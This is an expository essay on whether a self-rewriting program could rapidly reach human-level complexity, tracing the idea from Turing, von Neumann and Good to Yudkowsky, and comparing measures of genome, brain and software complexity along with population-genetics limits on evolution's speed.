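# Whether self-improving software could rapidly reach human-level complexity

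## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. Computer scientists have discussed it since the first electronic computers, mostly as a possible route to machines as intelligent as people. In one version of the idea, a program that starts out no more complex than a simple animal rewrites its own code, keeps the changes that help, and reaches the complexity of a human being in far less time than the hundreds of millions of years that natural selection took to do the same.

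The argument for this version has four premises:

1. On some measure of complexity, the distance from a simple animal to a human is small.
2. Software can cover that distance faster than natural selection did.
3. The program stays evolvable as it grows, so that changes to it go on yielding improvements at a useful rate.
4. The added complexity becomes capability: the program can do more, and is not merely bigger.

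The conclusion is that a self-rewriting program could rapidly pass from animal-level to human-level complexity, and could then do roughly what a human can do.

Simple arithmetic joins the first three premises. Let *D* be the distance, in whatever units of complexity one has chosen, and let *r(x)* be the rate at which the program gains complexity when it has already gained *x* units. The time for the whole climb is

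$$T = \int_0^D \frac{dx}{r(x)}$$

which is just *D/r* if the rate never changes. Take an invented case: 1,000 units to cover, at ten units a day to begin with. At a constant rate the climb takes 100 days. If the rate halves after every hundred units, it takes 10,230 days, or about 28 years. If the rate doubles after every hundred units, it takes just under 20 days. A short distance and a fast start therefore settle very little until one knows how the rate changes as the program grows, and that is the business of premise 3.

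### Basic terms

A *bit* is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A DNA letter is one of four, so two such questions identify it, and ten letters hold at most twenty bits.

The *description length* of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million characters that repeat "ab" have a tiny description length because one line of code can print them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because nothing much shorter will reproduce it. *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation* (2024) applies this measure to neural networks and humans, and rates a network's complexity as negligible compared with a human's, on the grounds that a network repeats the same simple unit. This is true of the network's wiring plan, but also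 counting the billions of numbers that training sets inside a large network would give a much higher figure. The terms "animal-level" and "human-level" complexity therefore mean little unless the measure is specified.

The coin-toss record has a very long description but is useless. *Adaptive information* is a narrower quantity, which counts only the bits of a genome or program that have their values because selection or design favoured them. A position in a genome contributes zero if any of the four letters there would serve the animal equally well.

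*Search cost* is the number of trials, or the amount of computation, that it takes to find a design. Designs with the same description length can have very different search costs. A six-digit lock combination, for example, is about 20 bits long, and finding it by blind guessing takes half a million trials on average. If each wheel clicked on reaching its right digit, finding the combination would take at most sixty trials, although its length would still be about 20 bits.

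An *adaptation* is a change that helps an organism or program do better in its environment or at its task. The word also refers to the process that produces such changes. Thicker fur in a colder climate is an adaptation, and so is a change that makes a program store answers it has already computed instead of computing them again.

*Evolvability* is a system's capacity to produce heritable variants, a useful share of which are improvements. It depends heavily on the *genotype–phenotype map*, the relation between changes in a genome or code and the changes they cause in the organism or the program's behaviour. For example, two files might store the same drawing of a horse, one by listing the position of every line and the other by running a leg-drawing routine four times, with a single number setting the leg length. Changing a random number in the first file puts a line out of place, while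 changing the leg length in the second produces a taller or shorter horse, which somebody might prefer. Trial and error will therefore get much further with the second file. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wondering in 1969 how genes could represent such a variety of animals while small genetic changes still produced so many interesting changes in the organism.

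*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes recursive self-improvement as getting better "at getting better". A computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate settings for a program, produces improvements, but its breeding procedure stays the same. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) comes closer when run on its own source code, but still falls short. Yampolskiy supposes a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The compiler runs faster but has no new way of speeding up code.

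### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument began with Turing's (1950) estimate of the work needed to program a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and calculated that sixty programmers working at his own speed, a thousand digits a day, might write the program in fifty years. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again.

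Turing himself compared the process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to cure it. This is nearly the modern form of premise 2. There is also a trace of premise 1 in his hope that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism" and would be easy to program. But in Turing's scheme, a person rather than the machine makes the changes. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, Turing went further a year later, writing that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

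The mathematician John von Neumann described a paradox in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for publication after von Neumann's death (von Neumann, 1966, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*). A machine tool seems bound to be more complicated than its products, since it must contain a description of the product and rules for building it. Yet living things descend from vastly simpler ancestors. Von Neumann's solution was that machines below some minimum size can only build simpler machines, while a machine above that size can build its equal or its superior, and the process can become "explosive". He put the minimum in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen simple kinds of part, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

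The design behind this has three components: a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that starts the other two. When the assembly is given a description of itself, it reproduces, and any change to the description passes to its offspring. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann insisted that changes be inheritable because crystals also copy themselves in a trivial sense. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, accordingly treats the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. On that reading, the threshold belongs with premise 3, where it sets a minimum for evolvability but leaves open what happens far above it.

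Von Neumann used "complication" to mean an object's power to do things, "how involved its purposive operations are", and he said that nobody yet knew how to measure it. Premise 4 is true by definition if complexity has this meaning, but if complexity means description length, the premise is a claim about the world that could be false, as it plainly is for a record of coin tosses.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That is a strong claim, because it needs something like what the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis.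 As Yampolskiy also reports, this thesis holds that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Good's machine also begins above the human level, so his reasoning doesn't directly show whether software that begins at the level of an animal could reach the human level.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in 1966 that he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. In the passage, which Yampolskiy reproduces, he found it hard to say how close programs were to that point.

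Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, gave the version of the argument closest to the four premises. He calls the program it describes *seed AI*. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines this as a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence, rewrite its own source code without human help, and over many rounds reach or surpass human-equivalent reasoning. According to the entry, most of the difficulty lies in creating adequate starting conditions.

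### Adding adaptations and changing the process that finds them

Yudkowsky's argument that self-improvement could be rapid depends on distinguishing two levels of improvement. A process can add adaptations to the things it produces, or the process that finds the adaptations can itself change.

A cat's anatomy is intricate, but the process that produced it is simple: organisms mutate, recombine and reproduce, and the less successful variants die out. Over the history of life, natural selection produced adaptations in cats and every other organism but changed very little about how selection itself works. Yudkowsky allows some exceptions, such as the origin of cells and DNA and the invention of sexual recombination, and he points out that biologists organise the history of life around these few events. He sees human culture in much the same way. Writing and science changed how people make discoveries,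 but the brain still has the structure it had in the first farmers. Yampolskiy records Yudkowsky's name for the general pattern, "non-recursive optimization", in which one component does the optimising and a different component gets the benefit.

A program with access to all of its own code might do both. Suppose it looks for faster sorting routines by making random edits and timing the results. Any faster routine it finds is an adaptation. If the program then replaces its random edits with edits aimed at the slowest lines, every later search improves, whether for sorting routines or anything else. In the notation above, the faster routine adds to *x*, and the better way of choosing edits raises *r*.

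Yudkowsky thinks a weak program would gain nothing from access to its own code, much as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from an invitation to redesign its own brain. Yampolskiy mentions a stronger objection from some critics, that self-improvement needs more-than-human ability to start, which would make it a catch-22. Another worry is that each further step might take exponentially more rewriting than the last. Yudkowsky replies that selection acted on the human lineage with roughly constant strength, and that successive improvements do not seem to have taken exponentially longer to arrive. He regards these comparisons as analogies that support qualitative predictions at best.

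### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall reports a fairly widely held view in AI and cognitive science that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake, the *bootstrap fallacy*. Many people who had tried to build such systems came to this view from experience. Researchers had spent decades on programs that were supposed to keep improving by learning, only to see them "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level (Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko are the usual examples). Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and those with a general design "learned" only in the sense that somebody programmed them.

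A theoretical argument supports the same view. To generalise from a few examples, every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some conclusions over others. A stronger bias speeds up learning, but it also narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to settle on a solution that no small change improves. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful would be limited in what it could learn.

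Hall grants that the dictum is true of many particular machines, and that the experimental evidence up to 2007 favoured it, but he disputes generalising from those machines to all possible ones. His most relevant counterexample is evolution, which also builds structures by search. Each new structure enlarges the space of things to try next, so by the sceptics' reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, Hall infers that some technique keeps reducing the search as complexity grows, and he thinks it likely that programmers could adapt that technique for software once they understood it. Premise 3 is close to this inference. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, with the scientific community as the best existing example, but that a takeoff would be slower than others had imagined because it would need a whole community of AIs at the level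 of research scientists.

The dictum denies that programs can improve *without limit*, but the animal-to-human argument only requires them to reach the human level. Its conclusion would hold even if a program never improved beyond that. The record of past programs counts against the argument because they stalled at such low levels. However, that record covers hand-built learning systems and genetic programming from well before language models could write working code.

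### Which evidence bears on which premise

Measurements of genomes, brains and programs give the distance in premise 1. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, bears on premise 2 because it can put an upper bound on the adaptive information that selection adds per generation, and therefore on the pace that software has to beat. Multiplying that bound by the number of generations gives an upper bound on the whole distance in premise 1. Neither kind of evidence shows how much search is needed.

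The record of life (fossils and comparisons of living species) covers the only known climb to human-level complexity. It is relevant to premise 1, and also to premise 4 because it can show whether modest genetic changes ever produced large gains in ability.

Mathematical results concern premises 2 and 3. They can establish what a program is able to prove or discover about its own successors, and what resources this takes, though often for idealised programs that nobody could run. Experiments with evolving programs test premise 3 most directly, because an experimenter can watch whether useful variants become scarcer as the programs grow. When a language model proposes the edits, these experiments also test premise 2, since Turing expected informed changes to outpace random ones. Observations of AI development bear on premises 2 and 4, because they show how fast real systems improve and what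 they become able to do. These observations are the hardest evidence to interpret, because human researchers and growing quantities of hardware contribute to the same improvements.

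## How the complexity of animals, humans and programs is measured

Premise 1 concerns a distance in complexity, which depends on the scale used to measure it. A human is slightly simpler than a millimetre-long worm by one common measure, but nearly 300 million times more complex by another.

The worm is the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, one of the most thoroughly studied animals. Its genome length and gene count in the table come from *Advancing Strongyloides omics data*, and its neuron count comes from Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019). *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024) gives the mouse and human gene counts, and *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the length of the human genome and the number of human neurons. A tilde marks a commonly used round value. The chimpanzee's neuron count is the least certain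 figure in the table because it is extrapolated from brain size.

| Animal | Genome, one copy (DNA letters) | Protein-coding genes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 100 million | 19,981 | 302 |
| Fruit fly | ~140 million | ~14,000 | ~140,000 |
| Mouse | ~2.7 billion | 21,470 | ~70 million |
| Chimpanzee | ~3.1 billion | ~20,000 | ~28 billion |
| Human | 3.2 billion | 19,433 | 86 billion |

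### Letters, genes and cell types

Genome length is the number of DNA letters, and doubling it gives the storage capacity in bits. Genome length ranks these five animals roughly as expected, but only because of which five they are. The human genome is about average for a mammal, and many fish and amphibians have far larger ones. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times as long as ours, but nobody thinks it is 40 times as complex as a person. Genome length includes DNA that could have almost any other sequence without affecting the animal, so it can only set an upper limit on adaptive information.

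The usual fix is to count only the functional share of the genome, but that share depends heavily on how "functional" is defined. Cells copy a great deal of DNA into RNA, and if any such activity counts, most of the genome is functional. If only stretches preserved by natural selection count, the human share falls to about a tenth. The stricter definition comes closer to measuring adaptive information. It can still overcount, because some letters inside a preserved stretch are free to vary, and undercount, because recently evolved stretches have had little time to show signs of preservation.

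Gene number is nearly useless as a measure of complexity, even though genes do specific jobs. The worm has 548 more protein-coding genes than a human. Biologists did not expect this. *The status of the human gene catalogue* reports that estimates in the 1980s ran from 50,000 to 100,000 human genes and have dropped steadily since. The uncertainty in the human count is still larger than the gap between human and worm. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, merged the three main catalogues and found 21,871 genes, of which 2,603 were in dispute. The parasitic worm *Strongyloides ratti* has only 12,474 genes, so two worms can differ far more in gene number than a worm and a person.

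Gene counts remain a poor measure of complexity even when they include genes that don't code for proteins. The number of human genes for long non-coding RNA in the GENCODE catalogue rose from 19,095 to 35,934 in about two and a half years because sequencing methods improved. *Opportunities for RNA sequencing in physiology* gives totals for all kinds of genes of 78,691 in humans and 78,275 in mice in September 2025. Humans have many more recorded transcripts, the different RNA copies that cells make from the same genes, with 507,365 against 278,326, but the article attributes this mainly to researchers having used the newest sequencing machines less on mice.

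Counting cell types comes closer to measuring what people usually mean by complexity, because it counts different kinds of parts. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, lists cell diversity among the traits that researchers plot through time to look for trends. However, it is hard to decide where one cell type ends and the next begins. Textbooks used to list about 200 human cell types, but researchers who measure gene activity in single cells have sorted those of the human brain alone into thousands of clusters. Comparing two animals is fair only if researchers have examined both at the same resolution.

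### Neurons and their wiring

Neuron counts distinguish the animals much better. A human has about 285 million times as many neurons as the worm. The gap in synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, is wider still, with about 7,000 in the worm and some 100 trillion in a human. But a neuron count rises just as much when a pattern is repeated as when something new is added. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" wires up a grid of any size, so a grid of a billion neurons hardly takes a longer description than a grid of a thousand.

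A better measure would describe the wiring itself. Suppose a brain has *N* neurons and *S* synapses. Picking one target out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, so a complete list of connections takes about

$$S \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

Zador calculates how many bits it would take to list every connection in a human brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying the target of each synapse takes 37 bits, so the whole list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. One copy of the human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, so even if it encoded nothing else, it would be roughly 600,000 times too small to hold the list. For the worm, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a full grid of possible connections needs at most 90,000 bits, which its genome could hold about two thousand times over. For the mouse, *Constructive connectomics* gives about ten terabytes for a naive encoding of the connections, while the genome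 fits in less than one gigabyte.

Published figures for the complexity of the human brain vary widely because they encode its wiring in different ways. *Lost in translation* uses one bit per synapse and gives 10¹⁴ bits, which it describes as implausibly low. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* gives 3.1 × 10²¹ bits alongside a formula for a list of connections, but that formula would produce this figure only if each neuron had close to a billion connections. The figure looks more like the number of bits needed for a grid with a cell for every possible pair of neurons, with nearly all the cells empty.

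All these figures measure the information needed to write everything out, which is far more than the shortest description would need if the wiring has regularities. *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) tries to measure these regularities by compressing wiring diagrams. The compression ratio is near 1 for a diagram that hardly compresses and near 0 for one that a short code can reproduce. The human diagram takes less information to describe because it is dense locally and has few long-range links. However, it maps connections between brain regions, and regularities among regions may not carry over to single neurons. The shortest encoding would probably be a mechanism that grows the connections. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) argues that organisms transmit the mechanism that grows the brain's network, not the network itself.

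### Information about an environment

*Physical complexity*, which the physicist Christoph Adami introduced, is the nearest thing to a working measure of adaptive information. Line up the genomes of many members of a well-adapted population and look at one position at a time. If every genome has an A there, selection has presumably weeded out the alternatives, and the position contributes two bits. If half have an A and half a G, it contributes one bit, and if all four letters are equally common it contributes nothing. For a genome of *L* letters,

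$$C = 2L - \sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{b} p_{i,b}\log_2 p_{i,b}$$

where *p* is the frequency of letter *b* at position *i*, and *H* is therefore the remaining uncertainty about that position, in bits.

This works well for a large population of digital organisms or microbes that has had time to vary wherever variation is harmless. It works badly for people. Any two humans agree at about 999 letters in 1,000 because they share fairly recent ancestors, and a naive application would credit almost the whole genome with being adaptive. The formula also takes positions one by one, so it misjudges letters that matter only in combination. (Robert Worden's measure of genetic information, the basis of his speed limit on evolution, works on an animal's traits instead of its letters.)

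Krakauer's version is more general. He measures complexity as the *mutual information* between genomes and environments, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. He concludes that organisms cannot be more complex than the environment that selects them, although they can raise this limit by altering that environment. If the same holds for programs, an experimenter who selects programs with a simple test can't expect them to accumulate more adaptive information than the test contains, however long the experiment runs. If a large program emerged from such an experiment, something other than adaptive information would account for its size.

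### The genome calculation

A popular way to estimate the complexity of a human is to count the DNA letters in an ordinary human cell. There are 6.2 billion, and at two bits each they come to 12.4 billion bits, or 1.55 gigabytes, which is less than a current installation of Microsoft Word. If a tenth of the letters are functional, those come to 155 megabytes.

Those 6.2 billion letters include two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and the sets are nearly identical. Counting one set halves everything:

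$$3.1\times10^{9}\ \text{letters}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} = 775\ \text{MB}, \qquad 775\ \text{MB}\times 0.1 \approx 78\ \text{MB}$$

The smaller figure is the better estimate of description length because the second set can be described by listing its differences from the first. At one difference per thousand letters, that list would take only about five megabytes. The same calculation gives 25 megabytes for the worm's entire genome. Depending on how much of that is functional, from none to all of it, the difference between worm and human on this scale is 53 to 78 megabytes.

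The result depends on the estimate that a tenth of the genome is functional, and it assumes that each functional letter carries the full two bits. A more basic doubt is whether a genome fully describes the animal.

### Whether the genome bounds the brain

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a calculation of this kind to argue that the brain's design is simpler than most people suppose. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the steps. Three billion base pairs (pairs of matching letters on DNA's two strands) make six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Lossless compression brings that down to 50 million bytes. About half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. (The 25-megabyte bound that some writers derive from mutation rates is a separate calculation about the whole genome.)

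The compression step is shaky. Kurzweil put the whole compressed genome at 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and at 50 to 100 million in Terasem Journals. His standard example of redundancy is the Alu sequence, which he says occurs 300,000 times. But Alu is only about 300 letters long, so that many perfect copies would fill 90 million letters, or 3% of the genome. Repeats like that can't account for a sixteenfold reduction. The 50 million bytes make more sense as a guess at the size of the functional part, which would put them not far from the 78 megabytes above.

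Myers disputed the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. He argued that it contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain develops through countless interactions between cells. His example was the protein RHEB, which is 184 amino acids long, or about 12 bytes at Kurzweil's rate. What RHEB does depends on its interactions with other proteins, which biologists had to work out by experiment. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reconstruct the brain from the genome and had only meant to show that a comparable system wouldn't need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the information in a seed sets no upper bound on a process that keeps adding information. He said nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that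 operating systems and computer games must be simple.

Information theory does supply a bound here, but with more terms in it than Kurzweil used. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin for the general result that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it. Writing *K* for description length, and *c* for a constant that doesn't depend on the particular brain, we get

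$$K(\text{brain}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{cell and chemistry}) + K(\text{environment}) + K(\text{chance}) + c$$

Most of the quarrel is about the size of the last three *K* terms.

The term for the cell and its chemistry is certainly not zero, because DNA does nothing without machinery to read it, and description length always depends on the machine that reads the description. But worms and humans share the laws of chemistry and nearly all of the reading machinery, much of which the genome itself encodes. The term therefore mostly cancels in a comparison of the two animals, which is all that premise 1 requires. It does not cancel in a comparison of a human with a program. The genome doesn't need to describe how proteins fold, because the cell's chemistry handles that, but a programmer would have to simulate folding or find another route to the same result, and nobody knows how many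 megabytes either would take.

Chemistry generates a great deal of intricate structure from short instructions, but it does not select the particular structures an animal needs. A video game can likewise generate a whole continent from a ten-digit seed, but a player who wants a bridge at one particular ford has to try seeds until one produces it. An innate link between brain cells makes a starving animal spend less energy on keeping warm, and nothing in chemistry favours that link over thousands of similar ones that would do harm. Something has to select it, and the genome is the only known form of inheritance with room for many such choices.

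The environment is a better candidate. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) argues that no brain exists before interaction with its environment, since the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) describes how a genome can become shorter when development or the outside world reliably supplies some signal, because the genome no longer has to encode it. The genome alone would then understate the complexity of the design, and an engineer who copied only the genome would have to supply the missing signals. However, most of the known signals can be described in a few words, even indispensable ones such as light reaching both eyes while the visual system develops.

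Chance contributes by far the most information to any individual brain. Myers says that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, note that genetically identical animals develop differently even in effectively identical surroundings. In principle, such accidents could account for most of the roughly 10¹⁵ bits in a list of one baby's synapses. But those bits aren't part of the design, because another baby with different accidents also has a working brain.

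Kurzweil has the stronger case on the narrow question of how much information the design of a newborn human brain contains. Tens of megabytes, plus some allowance for reliable surroundings, is a fair estimate of what distinguishes that design from a random arrangement of cells. Myers is right that this doesn't limit the complexity of the brain itself. His example of RHEB also shows, perhaps more importantly, that twelve bytes which took evolution an unknown number of trials to find can take years of laboratory work to understand.

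Biologists have long argued about the right metaphor for the genome. Mitchell and Cheney reject the blueprint, because distinct parts of the genome don't correspond to distinct parts of the animal, and they also criticize the program and the recipe. *Systems Biology* prefers a database that cells consult as needed. Mitchell and Cheney borrow their own metaphor from machine learning. They describe the genome as a compressed *generative model*, like the small set of numbers from which a neural network can produce endless new pictures of horses, and development as the decoder. In their account, this indirect encoding helps explain evolvability, so the metaphor is relevant to premise 3, but it makes little difference to the number of bits.

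### What a newborn has and what an adult has learned

Myers's comparison with the Intel chip fits learning much better than development. Operating systems and games are more complex than a chip because people write them elsewhere and load them in. An adult's vocabulary and memories also come from outside, and the genome places no tight limit on them. Estimates of an adult's complexity that scale up from the genome can therefore be badly wrong. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits for the capacity of human memory, at least 160,000 times the capacity of one copy of the genome, though nobody knows how much of that capacity people use.

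The line between design and learning isn't sharp. Zador describes deer mice that are raised by foster mothers of another species but still dig burrows in their own species' style, so the burrowing must be innate. Face recognition is partly innate and partly learned. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but each person has to learn which faces belong to whom. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is more like burrowing than face recognition, and that humans spend an unusual amount of time learning.

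The argument about software depends on which of the two is the target. A program with the design of a newborn brain would be within 78 megabytes of a worm on the scale above, but, like Turing's child machine, it would need an education before it could do what an adult does. Software has an advantage at this stage because one program can copy what another has learned, bit for bit, whereas every human child has to start again.

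Shuvaev and colleagues used neural networks to test whether a code as compact as a genome can carry skills that work from birth. They trained a network with about 600,000 *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of its connections, to read handwritten digits. They also trained a second network, which stood for the genome and had only about 2,000 parameters, to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the first network from the neurons' labels. They alternated the two kinds of training. With its connections set by the small network's predictions, the large network reached 94% accuracy before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. This was a 322-fold compression, and at 1,038-fold the accuracy was still 79%. On a harder task with colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for a fully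 trained network.

Real genomes would have to compress a brain's wiring several hundred times more than even the 1,038-fold case, and skill at reading digits did not transfer to recognising clothes. So the experiment supports the principle but does not show that it extends to a human cortex. The researchers also got their 2,000 numbers by repeatedly training the large network, so finding the short description took more work than using the long one.

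### Lines of code and model parameters

The same result shows why a parameter count is a poor measure of complexity. Zador notes that a fully connected network of *N* neurons has *N* + *N*² parameters, so doubling the neurons nearly quadruples the count, whether or not there is more to store. If 2,000 numbers can recreate most of what 600,000 parameters do, the count overstated the network's complexity by a factor of hundreds. Parameters are the closest thing in software to synapses, and counting either is misleading for the same reason.

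Lines of code are a poor measure of a program's complexity for a different reason. The count depends on the programmer's habits and on the language, since a routine for solving equations may take one line in one language and several pages in another. File size avoids differences in layout but still includes waste. Word used to fit on a few floppy disks and now takes up about two gigabytes, mostly because storage became cheap. Programs can be much smaller when programmers have a reason to save space. The game .kkrieger, a three-dimensional shooter with textures and music, takes up less than 100 kilobytes because the program generates its own scenery. *Comparative analysis of genome code complexity and manufacturability with engineering benchmarks* compares genomes with compiled software, but acknowledges that equating DNA with computer instructions may oversimplify. Selection may also have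 removed much more waste from the functional parts of genomes than software companies remove from their products, so a megabyte of genome is a poor equivalent of a megabyte of Word.

The complexity of a modern AI system, like that of a person, can be measured in two ways. The code that builds and trains the system is short and roughly analogous to the genome. The trained parameters take up far more space and correspond to an experienced brain.

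### Why random strings score highest

Description length has the well-known flaw that nothing scores higher than random noise. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n*, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits, so almost every string is about as hard to compress as a record of coin tosses. A program could raise its description length at any speed by appending random characters to itself.

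Two measures try to correct for this. The physicist Charles Bennett's *logical depth* asks how long the shortest description takes to run. More exactly, it is the least running time among all programs that print the string and are within some small number of bits, *s*, of the shortest:

$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,\text{time}(p) : p \text{ prints } x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}$$

A random string is shallow because its shortest program contains the string and prints it immediately. A million repetitions of "ab" are shallow too. An object is deep if it has a short description but takes a long computation to produce from that description. Zador gives an example, a wiring rule that amounts to "find the network that plays Go as well as possible". The rule is one line long, but carrying it out would take an enormous amount of computation.

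The computer scientist Moshe Koppel proposed a measure called *sophistication*, which splits a description into a part that captures the regularities and a part that supplies the accidental details, and counts only the length of the first. The first part is the shortest one found in any two-part description whose total length is close to the minimum. For coin tosses, the first part is trivial ("copy what follows") and the second contains the tosses. For a newborn's brain, the first part would contain the developmental rules and the second the particular branching of each neuron. Sophistication is thus close to what Kurzweil was trying to estimate, and it leaves out exactly the information that Myers insisted on.

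Nobody can use either measure on an animal, because both depend on the length of the shortest program for a given string, and no general procedure finds that program. Compression software gives only an upper bound on its length. Both measures also depend on how far above the minimum length a program is allowed to be. Depth also depends on what kind of program the shortest one is. The shortest description of the human genome might be a program that starts with simple physical laws and simulates the history of life until the genome appears. In that case, the depth would include most of the computation in evolution's search. If the shortest description is a compressed list of letters, the depth would be small and would include none of that search.

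### Distance without effort or ability

A computer can copy 78 megabytes, the difference between a worm and a human, in well under a second. Finding the right 78 megabytes is what takes time, and the number of possible files of that size has more than 180 million digits. No sensible search would go through them blindly, but we can't tell from the length of the finished file how much faster a better search would be.

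We also can't predict what added complexity will do from the size of the difference. Chimpanzee and human genomes are within a few per cent of each other in length, and humans have about three times as many neurons. Nobody could predict from those two numbers alone that humans would build telescopes.

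## Population genetics: how fast selection can add information

Natural selection works by letting some offspring breed and not others, so the number of offspring limits how much it can do in one generation. Suppose that a fraction *s* of the offspring survive to breed, and that a fraction *p* of the newborns carry some heritable variant. Even if every carrier survives, carriers cannot make up more than *p/s* of the survivors. Writing *p′* for their new share,

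$$p' \le \frac{p}{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log_2\frac{1}{p} - \log_2\frac{1}{p'} \le \log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

If a fraction *p* of newborns carry a variant, log₂(1/*p*) measures in bits how improbable it is that a random newborn carries it, and reaches zero when every newborn does. If a fraction *s* of offspring survive, selection can reduce this measure by at most log₂(1/*s*) bits per generation, which is one bit when half survive and three bits when two out of sixteen do. If half survive, a variant that starts in one newborn in 1,024 needs at least ten generations to become universal.

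Larger litters raise the limit only slowly. To reach ten bits per generation, each pair would need 2,048 offspring, of which only two bred. Actual gains are smaller than the limit because many animals die for reasons unrelated to their genes.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to quantify such a limit. According to a review essay in Inference, he reasoned that a new gene spreads only if its carriers out-reproduce everyone else, which implies extra deaths among the others, and a species can survive only so many. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, expressed this limit in bits. He defined genetic information as the improbability of a genome arising by chance, and showed that it grows in proportion to the fitness a population loses while one gene replaces another. His standard value for that loss gives about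 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

At Kimura's rate, selection would have added 12.5 megabytes since the Cambrian, about a sixth of the 78 megabytes that the functional tenth of the human genome could hold. The two figures are compatible if many functional letters carry well under two bits, or if much of the information is older than the Cambrian. Kimura's rate may also be too low.

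### Worden's speed limit

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates and defends a limit Worden first published in 1995. He uses a quantity called *genetic information in the phenotype*, which measures how narrowly a species has settled on particular observable traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. If two species both average 50 kilograms, but typical deviations are 10 kilograms in one and 5 in the other, the less variable species also has one more bit. The measure can compare two species or two generations, but it gives no absolute total because biologists can always find more traits to add.

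For a species with *N* offspring per pair, Worden's long-run limit is about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, the same as the simple limit above. All the animal's traits share this limit. He estimates that the total rate is typically a few bits per generation, and that the rate for any one part of the body is typically a small fraction of a bit. The limit applies only to long-run averages. For example, if moles lost their eyes through a single genetic switch but kept the genes for building eyes, their descendants could recover the whole complex organ in a few generations.

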